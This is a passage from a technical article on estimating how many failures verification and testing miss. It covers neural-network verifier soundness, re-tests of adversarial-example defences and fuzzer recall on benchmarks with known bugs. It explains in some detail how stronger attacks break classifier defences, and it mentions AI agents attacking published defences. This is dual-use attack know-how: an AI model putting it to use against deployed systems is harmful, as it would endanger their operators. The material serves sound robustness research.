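Verifiers did little better than attacks at finding the hidden counterexamples. PyRAT found none, and no verifier found any in the vision transformers, the tanh networks or the networks with two convolutional layers. The better version of α,β-CROWN found about 10 of the 206, a count calculated from the published averages. It timed out on most of the rest, which at least leaves those cases in the unresolved part of the bracket.

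SoundnessBench can miss bugs too. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and checked whether four of the benchmark's networks revealed them. When they shrank the bounds that the verifiers computed, a false certificate appeared only after a reduction of 26% to 50%, depending on the network and verifier. When they made the verifiers discard subproblems at random, a false certificate appeared only after 38% to 45% were discarded. A verifier that randomly skipped a third of its subproblems would therefore have passed this test.

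### The state of verification in 2026

The most recent large set of results comes from the competition held in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the cases. This figure does not carry over to networks in general, because the people who proposed each set of cases chose networks and time limits with the competition in mind.

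A separate test used α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image on a full set of 10,000 test images for each network, and it left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) unresolved. The unresolved share ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks.

Two of these networks classify small colour photographs at ε = 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other. In the table, every image that was neither certified nor unresolved counts as a failure.

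| Network | Clean errors | Certified | Unresolved | True worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.46% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 27.4% to 34.0% |
| Wide | 14.63% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 25.4% to 39.7% |

The ranges overlap, so even 1,000 seconds per image doesn't establish which network is more robust. An attack that found every counterexample α,β-CROWN found on the wide network could have a miss rate anywhere from zero, if all the unresolved images are safe, to 57%, if they all fail.

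### Wrong answers and how the competition checks them

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring rules that the organisers kept for 2026. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. When tools disagree, the one that reports a failure must supply a valid counterexample.

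Until 2026, the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance when they checked whether a counterexample's input was within the specified limits. One tool could therefore prove that no failure existed within the exact limits while another reported a failure slightly outside them, and both could count as correct. Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample stands and can show that another tool's proof is false. If the output violates it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof.

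The tally of incorrect results for 2026 varies enormously:

- **No incorrect results:** Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright.
- **One or two:** α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, and SobolBox had two.
- **More than two:** ACT had 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955.

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, for instance, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 came from one set of sentence classifiers.

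Two sets of cases give a clearer view because their designers knew the answers in advance. In SAT ReLU, each network encodes a random logical formula and has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies that formula. Half of the 100 formulas can be satisfied. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 cases on two new networks, some with hidden counterexamples.

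| Tool | SAT ReLU: proofs (of 50) | SAT ReLU: counterexamples (of 50) | SAT ReLU: incorrect | SoundnessBench: proofs | SoundnessBench: counterexamples | SoundnessBench: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
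| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for counterexamples with PGD alone. It found none in SoundnessBench, where at least 45 cases have one. The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, found most of them. They did much better than the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues had tested, although the networks and time limits were different. The team behind α,β-CROWN also designed SoundnessBench, which may have helped their tool. Another group built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it finished second overall without an incorrect result.

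The 2026 scores did not yet depend on the known answers. A tool lost points for a false proof only if a competitor found a valid counterexample, though the organisers say they will explore using the known answers in future. The weakness of this rule shows most clearly in the set of vision transformers, where ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and α,β-CROWN, the next best, managed 123. The designers had already removed cases in which PGD found a counterexample, and no tool found one in the rest, so ACT got full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but its score is not good evidence of that. On another set of image classifiers, ACT proved 35 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 127. Requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can verify would be a better check, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

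### When a correct proof does not cover the deployed network

Even a correct proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds after each operation, so its output can depend on the number format and the order of the operations. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 should give 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 16,777,217 and so the addition changes nothing. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or if the computer does the subtraction before adding 1. Graphics processors often determine the order of operations, and that order can change with the hardware, the software or the number of inputs they process together.

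Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) used sums of this kind to build digit-recognition networks whose accuracy depends on how they are run. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one number format and 0.11% in the other. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when the same software handled ten at once.

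Szász and colleagues then tried eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten set-ups detected the easiest of the networks that depend on the order of operations. None was reliable on the hardest of those networks or on the one that depends on the number format. One of the eight verifiers was MIPVerify, the tool that Tjeng and colleagues built for their exact counts. This casts little doubt on those counts, because Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive verifiers. The hardest order-dependent network also never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so the danger it poses remains theoretical.

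In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly when two labels have almost equal scores. But a worst-case search looks for those inputs, and Szász and colleagues cite work in which changing the order of operations was enough to produce counterexamples.

They also prove that one common way of computing bounds does cover the deployed network if the verifier performs operations in the same order and with the same rounding as the deployment. That is feasible only when the order is fixed and known. A tester can run an attack directly on the deployed system, so any counterexample found there is real. The lower bound on the failure rate therefore holds in deployment, but the upper bound needs a proof that accounts for the hardware and software.

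### How large a network a complete method can handle

The number of parameters (adjustable values) in a network is a poor predictor of whether a verifier will succeed. The table shows the best tool's results on each set in the 2026 competition, excluding ACT's unconfirmed proofs for the vision transformers.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
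| Residual network, 200 types of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Residual networks, 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN settled every case for VGG-16, the largest network and far bigger than the vision transformers, but there were only 18 cases and some allowed changes to a single pixel. For the binarised traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no case safe. The percentages also depend on how cases were selected, because the designers of the residual-network and transformer sets removed those that a simple verifier could already certify.

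Transformers are hard to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation than simpler networks. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The networks also had to withstand only tiny changes, of 1/255 per colour value.

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to language. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then uses those numbers to sort the sentence into one of two classes. Verifiers examine only that small network. They check every point in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its generated rewordings. Other rewordings can fall outside the box and go unchecked, and a counterexample inside it need not correspond to any real sentence.

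No complete method yet works on a full-sized language model. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main techniques still apply only to small networks, although progress suggests that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. Part of the difficulty is that researchers still lack an adequate mathematical description of which changes to a text preserve its meaning, whereas for an image, ε defines exactly which changes the test allows.

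Several groups are looking for ways around this. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on ZonoGPT, a method for large GPT models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates types of transformer to simpler abstract machines in the hope of obtaining formal guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guaranteed bound on the probability of rare unsafe behaviour, which would limit the frequency failure rate but not the worst-case rate.

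## Image-classifier defences re-tested with stronger attacks

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, which are changes to a classifier or its training intended to make it hard to attack. Most of the resulting networks are too large or too unusual for a complete method, so nobody knows their true failure counts. The best available comparison is with a later, stronger attack on the same network, which gives only a relative miss rate.

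Papers on defences report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. Suppose the developers' own attack left a robust accuracy of A, a later attack left B, and the network labels a share C of the unaltered images correctly. The first attack's relative miss rate is then

(A − B) / (C − B).

Many re-tests don't report clean accuracy, C. Using 100% instead counts clean errors as failures found, so the resulting relative miss rate is a lower bound.

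### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that part of the defence's design deprives the attack of a useful gradient without removing the counterexamples.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so changing a pixel from one to the other doesn't affect the network's output, and the gradient is zero. Just above 0.7 the code gains a seventh 1 and the output may jump, but the gradient at 0.66 doesn't reflect this. PGD therefore has no direction to follow, and running it for a thousand steps instead of ten doesn't help. The network can still misread an image in which many pixels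 have crossed a threshold.

Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. They describe two other types:

- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random on each run, so a gradient from one run may be useless on the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control along the way.

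Each type requires a different change to the attack. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation, as attacks on binarised networks do. For the thermometer code, they replaced each step with a ramp. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many runs. For long chains, they either used the smooth approximation again or rewrote the problem to avoid the chain.

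The repaired attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The thermometer-encoded network's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, below that of ordinary adversarial training without the encoding. Its developers had trained it against an attack that was bad at finding counterexamples.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They used a gradient-free attack where gradients were useless. It shifts the pixels in random directions by small but finite amounts and measures how the network's scores respond. Their term for the undercount, the gap between a network's true and measured risk, is the network's "obscurity" to the attack.

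The table gives the results for which both figures are available. The last column is the minimum relative miss rate, with clean errors included.

| Defence | Re-tested by | Claimed | Re-measured | Missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% | 71% |
| Rebuilding parts of the image | Athalye and colleagues | over 60% | 0% | 60% |
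| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% | 41% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% | 33% |
| Learned denoiser | Uesato and colleagues | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| PixelDefend | Uesato and colleagues | 75% | under 10% | 72% |
| Random resizing and padding | Uesato and colleagues | 36% | under 1% | 35% |
| JPEG compression | Uesato and colleagues | 15% | 0% | 15% |

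PixelDefend, which nudges each image towards more typical ones before classifying it, appears twice. The two teams used different attacks and both ended near 10%, which is some evidence that the re-measured figure is close to the truth. But they started from different evaluations of the defence, so the first search's miss rate is either 41% or 72%, depending on which evaluation is used.

Plain adversarial training held up in both studies. Uesato and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy with PGD, and on only 0.2% of images PGD failed but their gradient-free attack succeeded.

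Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- an attack without access to the network's internals does better than one with full access;
- the attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change;
- random guessing finds counterexamples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger radius does not produce more failures.

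Developers began to treat a network without these signs of hidden gradients as sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a network can hide its gradients without showing the signs. An automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to hide their gradients, though 12 cases are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely.

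### AutoAttack on dozens of published models

A handful of broken defences is too small a sample to estimate a typical undercount. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran one fixed procedure, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, a third attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

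The improved PGD adjusts its step size automatically. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at various fixed step sizes, the loss levelled off at a lower value than the improved version reached. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses the standard loss, which is prone to the zero-loss problem that Lee and Chandrakasan describe. The other uses a ratio of scores:

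−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score for the right label and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scaling up all the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, which avoids the problem. On one network with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, the version with the standard loss left a robust accuracy of 89.48%. With the ratio it left 0.49%, and when Croce and Hein aimed the attack at each wrong label in turn, nothing was left.

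AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the one exception, the developers had run PGD from 180 starting points, and their figure was within 0.03 points of AutoAttack's. All nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower figures than the developers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

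Most of the drops were much smaller. Across the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main table, the median was 3.9 points. Applying the formula to each model gives a median relative miss rate of 15%, with the middle half between 7% and 38%. (These rates are approximate, because some developers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the models.)

Among the 28 networks that classify small colour photographs and were tested at a radius of about 8/255, the developers' attacks had missed at most 16% of the failures for 19 networks and between 31% and 61% for the other nine. Correcting every network by the median share missed would overcorrect many of the 19 and badly undercorrect the nine.

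A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large miss rate. One digit classifier's accuracy under attack fell only 6.5 points, from 97.35% in the developers' tests to 90.85% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on clean images was 99.35%, so the developers had found failures on 2% of the images and AutoAttack found them on 8.5%, which means the developers' search had missed 76% of the failures AutoAttack found.

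*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that undercounted failures may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether very large networks are easier to attack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works, unlike a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports adaptive attacks on 13 defences from leading conferences. The developers of nearly all of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13. The developers of 12 confirmed the results.

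The table shows the defences with comparable accuracy figures. Several of the others were measured by how often a detector flagged the attack or how much the attack had to change the image.

| Defence | Claimed | Re-measured | Missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | 55% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | 50% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | 48% |
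| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% | 29% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | 26% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | 23% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated version | 30% | 11% | 21% |

Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.5% to 57%, but almost all of that gain disappeared under stronger attacks.

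The ensemble-diversity defence was originally tested with only 10 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same attack but made the steps three times larger, and robust accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and more steps did not lower it further. Repeating the attack three times per image brought it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and to zero after a few repeats. Stopping the search when accuracy levelled off at 250 steps would therefore have overstated the network's robust accuracy by 10 percentage points.

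#### A worked example: k-winners-take-all

In this defence, each layer passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is accurate only within a very small region. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the developers' 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find counterexamples by chance.

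Croce and Hein give the figures needed for a miss rate. The network labelled 79.28% of the unaltered images correctly, and the developers claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Their attack had therefore found failures on 26.88% of the images. AutoAttack's four parts performed very differently:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest-change attack | 79.28% |
| Improved PGD, standard loss | 39.99% |
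| Improved PGD, ratio of scores | 32.34% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

The smallest-change attack found no failures, and the attack that doesn't use gradients found nearly as many as all four attacks combined. AutoAttack found failures on 79.28 − 18.50 = 60.78% of the images. The developers had missed 33.90 of those 60.78 percentage points, a relative miss rate of 56%.

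Tramèr and colleagues then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. If they tested the same network, the developers' relative miss rate rises to 66%, and AutoAttack's is 23%. The network may be different, because they quote a claimed accuracy of 50.0% instead of 52.4%.

Four defences appear in both studies. AutoAttack succeeded only partially against two of them, while Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely against both. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate a defence thoroughly. AutoAttack also could not evaluate many of the 13 defences they tested, including those that detect and reject suspicious images.

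### Planting counterexamples to test the attack

Re-testing can show that an attack was weak only after someone has built a stronger one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a check that developers can run without waiting for a stronger attack. Developers plant counterexamples in the network and see whether their attack finds them.

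For each test image, the tester picks random points well inside the allowed region and others on its edge. The tester then replaces the network's last layer with one trained to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. If the new layer can't separate the two sets perfectly, the tester skips that image. Otherwise, every edge point is a known counterexample. The rest of the network stays the same, so anything in it that hinders the attack should still do so.

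The tester now runs the original attack on the modified network. The attack's recall on planted failures is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also try random guessing with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If guessing succeeds almost as often, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. One attack found a planted counterexample for only 4% of the images. Its code had left part of the network updating itself during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all the planted counterexamples, and the defence's measured robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another evaluation had ignored the detector meant to reject altered images. A new attack that took the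 detector into account cut robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%, so the first search had missed about 99% of the known failures.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack itself was sound, but the developers had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label rather than the correct label, so it sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. The test can't reveal this mistake because the modified network always labels the unaltered image correctly. In the other, the planted counterexamples were too easy to find, and random guessing found them more than 75% of the time.

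All 13 evaluations were therefore weak, and later attacks had already exposed most of them. The 11 out of 13 figure measures how well the test recognises a weak evaluation, not how common weak evaluations are.

A tester also cannot divide the number of failures found by the test score to get the true number, because the score depends on how hard the tester makes the planted counterexamples to find. Moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the edge points leaves less room for counterexamples, which lowers a weak attack's score while a suitable attack's stays at 100%. The test is demanding enough that four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had broken the defences, which suggests that still stronger attacks exist.

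### Which defences get a second test

Re-testers often pick defences that look weak. Uesato and colleagues say they suspected that every defence they chose, except adversarial training, was weak, and they were right each time. Averaging re-test results would therefore overstate how much a typical paper underestimates the failure rate.

The other studies selected defences differently. Athalye and colleagues took every defence presented at one conference and claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access, except those with proofs. Their result of seven out of nine is therefore hard to dismiss as cherry-picking, but it covers only one year. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and published results for every one they initially selected. Croce and Hein's sample is the broadest, but some developers did not reply or could not supply a model. If those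 developers tested their defences less carefully than the others did, the typical miss rate is higher than 15%.

Re-tests also cover only a small part of the field. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, filtered more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that were potentially about defences against altered images. They count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. When they tried to run the code for published defences, they could not get the vast majority working within a few hours, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions. They got working code from 46 papers.

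This selection probably raises the average relative miss rate, while measuring against an imperfect reference lowers it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### The record in 2026

AutoAttack is now the usual first test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool, and studies such as *VanillaBench* (2026) take their figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on it. Some researchers run a reduced version to save computing time. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), leaving out one of the four attacks and using a quarter of the test images gave accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

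Croce and Hein measured undercounts in evaluations that had not used AutoAttack, so their figures are a poor guide to the undercount in papers that use it from the start. RobustBench gives a better idea of what AutoAttack misses, because it also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each network. The table shows the top two entries for each of two standard sets of small colour photographs, one with 10 types of object and the other with 100.

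| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known | AutoAttack's relative miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 types, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% | 0% |
| 10 types, second place (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 11% |
| 100 types, first place | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% | under 0.1% |
| 100 types, second place (MeanSparse) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 8% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that someone else has already trained, and its developers applied it to the two first-place networks. Under AutoAttack alone, both networks seem more robust with the operation, and MeanSparse would top both lists. But PGD with a smooth approximation of the operation, the same kind of fix that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018, shows that both networks are slightly less robust than they were without it. The zero for first place means only that nobody has reported a better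 attack.

The leaderboard also leaves out many of the defences on which AutoAttack would be least reliable. Its entry rules require a network to give the same answer each time it sees the same input and to contain no optimisation loop. RobustBench's organisers worry that developers will tailor new defences to AutoAttack, and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

Adaptive attacks take expert time, though AI agents might eventually do this work. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the papers and researchers' original code for 51 versions of defences that the team had managed to run, and asked them to produce counterexamples. The best agent succeeded against 21% of these. Another succeeded against only 13%, though it broke 75% of a separate set of 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. Testing a searcher on tidy examples can therefore greatly overstate its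 recall on researchers' own code. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

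## Fuzzing: known bugs missed and unknown bugs estimated

Researchers can measure recall more directly for ordinary software than for published defences, by putting known bugs into a program and counting how many a search finds. The usual search is fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google has fuzzed its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects. These totals do not show how many bugs the fuzzers missed.

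Most popular fuzzers are coverage-guided. They start with a few sample files, called seeds. They repeatedly pick a seed, change some of its bytes at random and run the program on the result. Code added to the program records which branches ran. If an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed.

Suppose a program accepts a file only if it begins with the letters P, N and G, and checks them one at a time. Guessing all three bytes at random succeeds on average once in 16.8 million tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that starts with P, because that input makes the program run the next check. The fuzzer can therefore find the letters one at a time, with about 256 guesses at each byte, or fewer than a thousand in total.

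A crash usually indicates a bug, but the number of crashes is a poor measure of the number of bugs. In one competition, a system submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs that all exposed the same bug. A benchmark with known bugs avoids this problem by recording which bug each input exposed.

### Recall on known bugs

LAVA-M, an older benchmark, consists of four small Unix tools with 2,265 artificial bugs. Each bug makes the program access memory it shouldn't when part of the input equals a particular "magic" value. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, ten times each for 24 hours. Over the ten runs, AFL++ exposed 936 bugs (about 41%) and honggfuzz 825 (about 36%). The other five fuzzers exposed between two and five bugs each (at most about 0.2%).

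Most of this gap arises because recall on LAVA-M depends mainly on whether a fuzzer can match a four-byte magic value. If a program compares all four bytes in one step, an input that matches three of them reaches no new code, and a random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching all four. Honggfuzz replaces the comparison function with one that reports partial matches, so it can find the value piece by piece. The list of planted bugs also seems to be incomplete, because AFL++ exposed 48 bugs in a tool listed as having 44.

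Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma to test fuzzers on real bugs. They put bugs that developers had already fixed back into recent versions of seven widely used programs, including image, database and cryptography libraries. They also added a check beside each bug to record when the program runs the faulty code (the bug is "reached") and when the data would cause the fault ("triggered").

The main Magma experiment ran each of seven fuzzers ten times per target, for 24 hours each time. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the benchmark with nine programs and newer bugs, on which three fuzzers ran for 24 hours.

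| Benchmark | Bugs | Reached by any fuzzer | Triggered by any fuzzer | Triggered by the best fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Magma | 118 | 74 (63%) | 43 (36%) | 37 (31%) |
| Magma 1.3 | 127 | 77 (61%) | 43 (34%) | 40 (31%) |

The percentages are lower bounds on recall, because later changes to a program may have made some of the bugs impossible to trigger. In the original Magma, Hazimeh and colleagues had triggering inputs for only 54 of the 118 bugs. The seven fuzzers together found 80% of the triggerable bugs if only those 54 can be triggered, and 36% if all 118 can. The best single fuzzer missed between 31% and 69%.

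The 80% probably makes fuzzing look more effective than it is. Some of the inputs that confirmed a bug came from fuzzing, so the list of 54 over-represents bugs that fuzzers can find.

The fuzzers also differed much more in the newer version. AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. A tester using only libFuzzer would have missed at least 77% of the bugs that the three tools found together.

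#### Time and luck

A longer run can change both the recall and which fuzzer ranks first. Of the 43 bugs triggered in the original 24-hour runs, 19 took more than 20 hours on average. Honggfuzz was faster than its competitors over the first day, but in week-long runs a fuzzer called MOPT-AFL triggered 11 more bugs after the first 24 hours, none of which honggfuzz triggered.

The results also depend on chance, because fuzzers choose their changes at random. All seven consistently found 17 easy bugs within 24 hours, but the time to find others varied widely from run to run. The best fuzzer's 37 bugs are the total over ten runs, so a tester who runs it once should expect fewer. For example, a bug with a 30% chance of being found in one run has a 97% chance of being found at least once in ten.

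Several variants of the fuzzer AFL performed about equally well on most programs. Small differences in their average bug counts were usually not statistically significant.

### Why running the faulty code is not enough

In both versions of Magma, the fuzzers left more than 40% of the bugs they reached untriggered. The gap was wider for 57 older bugs adapted for Magma 1.3, of which the fuzzers reached 91% and triggered 34%.

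One bug in libpng, a library for reading PNG images, shows how this happens. For almost any colour image, libpng multiplies the width by 3, for the three colours of each pixel, and adds 1. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero when it passes about 4.3 billion. The result is zero for exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible widths, and that width causes a fault because libpng later divides by the result.

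Coverage can't guide the fuzzer towards the right width, because every wrong width makes the program run the same code. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug. The fastest was SymCC-AFL, which guesses inputs but can also solve equations taken from the program.

In the cryptography library OpenSSL, every fuzzer reached the code containing one bug within ten seconds, but triggering the bug took up to 20 hours on average. Testing can therefore run 90% of a program's code and still find a much smaller share of its bugs. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, but running the code on one input shows little about how it behaves on others.

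The choice of entry point also affects how quickly fuzzers find a bug. Fuzzers usually test a library through a small program, called a harness, that passes inputs to it. All the fuzzers found one bug in an image library faster with a harness written for fuzzing than with a general-purpose tool that used the same faulty code.

A fuzzer can trigger a bug and still miss it, because the program may not crash. Testers often add a sanitizer, which makes the program crash when it misuses memory or breaks certain other rules, but it cannot recognise every wrong result. For example, another libpng bug lets two records of the same colour table give different sizes, and no standard sanitizer detects the mismatch.

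Hazimeh and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping the program as soon as a fault's condition was met. Their recall figures therefore assume a judge that recognizes every triggered bug. In ordinary use, the same fuzzers would report fewer of the bugs they triggered.

### The exponential cost of the next bug

More computing power finds more bugs, but with steeply falling returns. Böhme and Falk studied almost 300 programs with two fuzzers, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they rescaled the times in their logs, treating six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight, for example.

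On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, finding linearly more vulnerabilities in the same time took exponentially more machines. If four machines find one more bug than two, it might take eight to find the next and 16 to find the one after that. Reaching new code followed a similar pattern.

With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to expose the same vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. A second team with many machines can therefore repeat a fuzzing campaign quickly, but finding the same bugs is weak evidence that no others exist.

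A simple model explains the pattern. If an input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, and the fuzzer draws inputs independently, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

[1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + …

Suppose a program has seven bugs, and the chance that an input triggers them is 1 in a million for the first, 1 in 10 million for the second, and so on down to 1 in a trillion. After 100 million inputs, the expected number of bugs found is 2.7, or 39% of the total. After a billion, it is 3.7, or 53%. Each tenfold increase in testing finds about one more bug until few remain.

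Böhme and Falk imagine a company that has stopped finding bugs, then uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would then need 100 times as many machines again to find about five more with the same fuzzer. At that rate, doubling the number of machines finds only about 0.75 of a new bug on average. If bugs turn up at random, a doubled search would find nothing new almost half the time, even though more bugs remained.

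The rule is an average and may not hold for every program. In a network-analysis tool, increasing the number of simulated machines from eight to 64 added no new coverage in 45 minutes. In an XML library, coverage jumped unexpectedly late in the test. When Böhme and Falk continued that test for three months, they saw two phases of steady growth, and extrapolating from the first would have given the wrong forecast. Their analysis also assumes that machines share discoveries instantly, so finding each new bug actually takes more effort than it predicts.

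### Estimating what has not appeared yet

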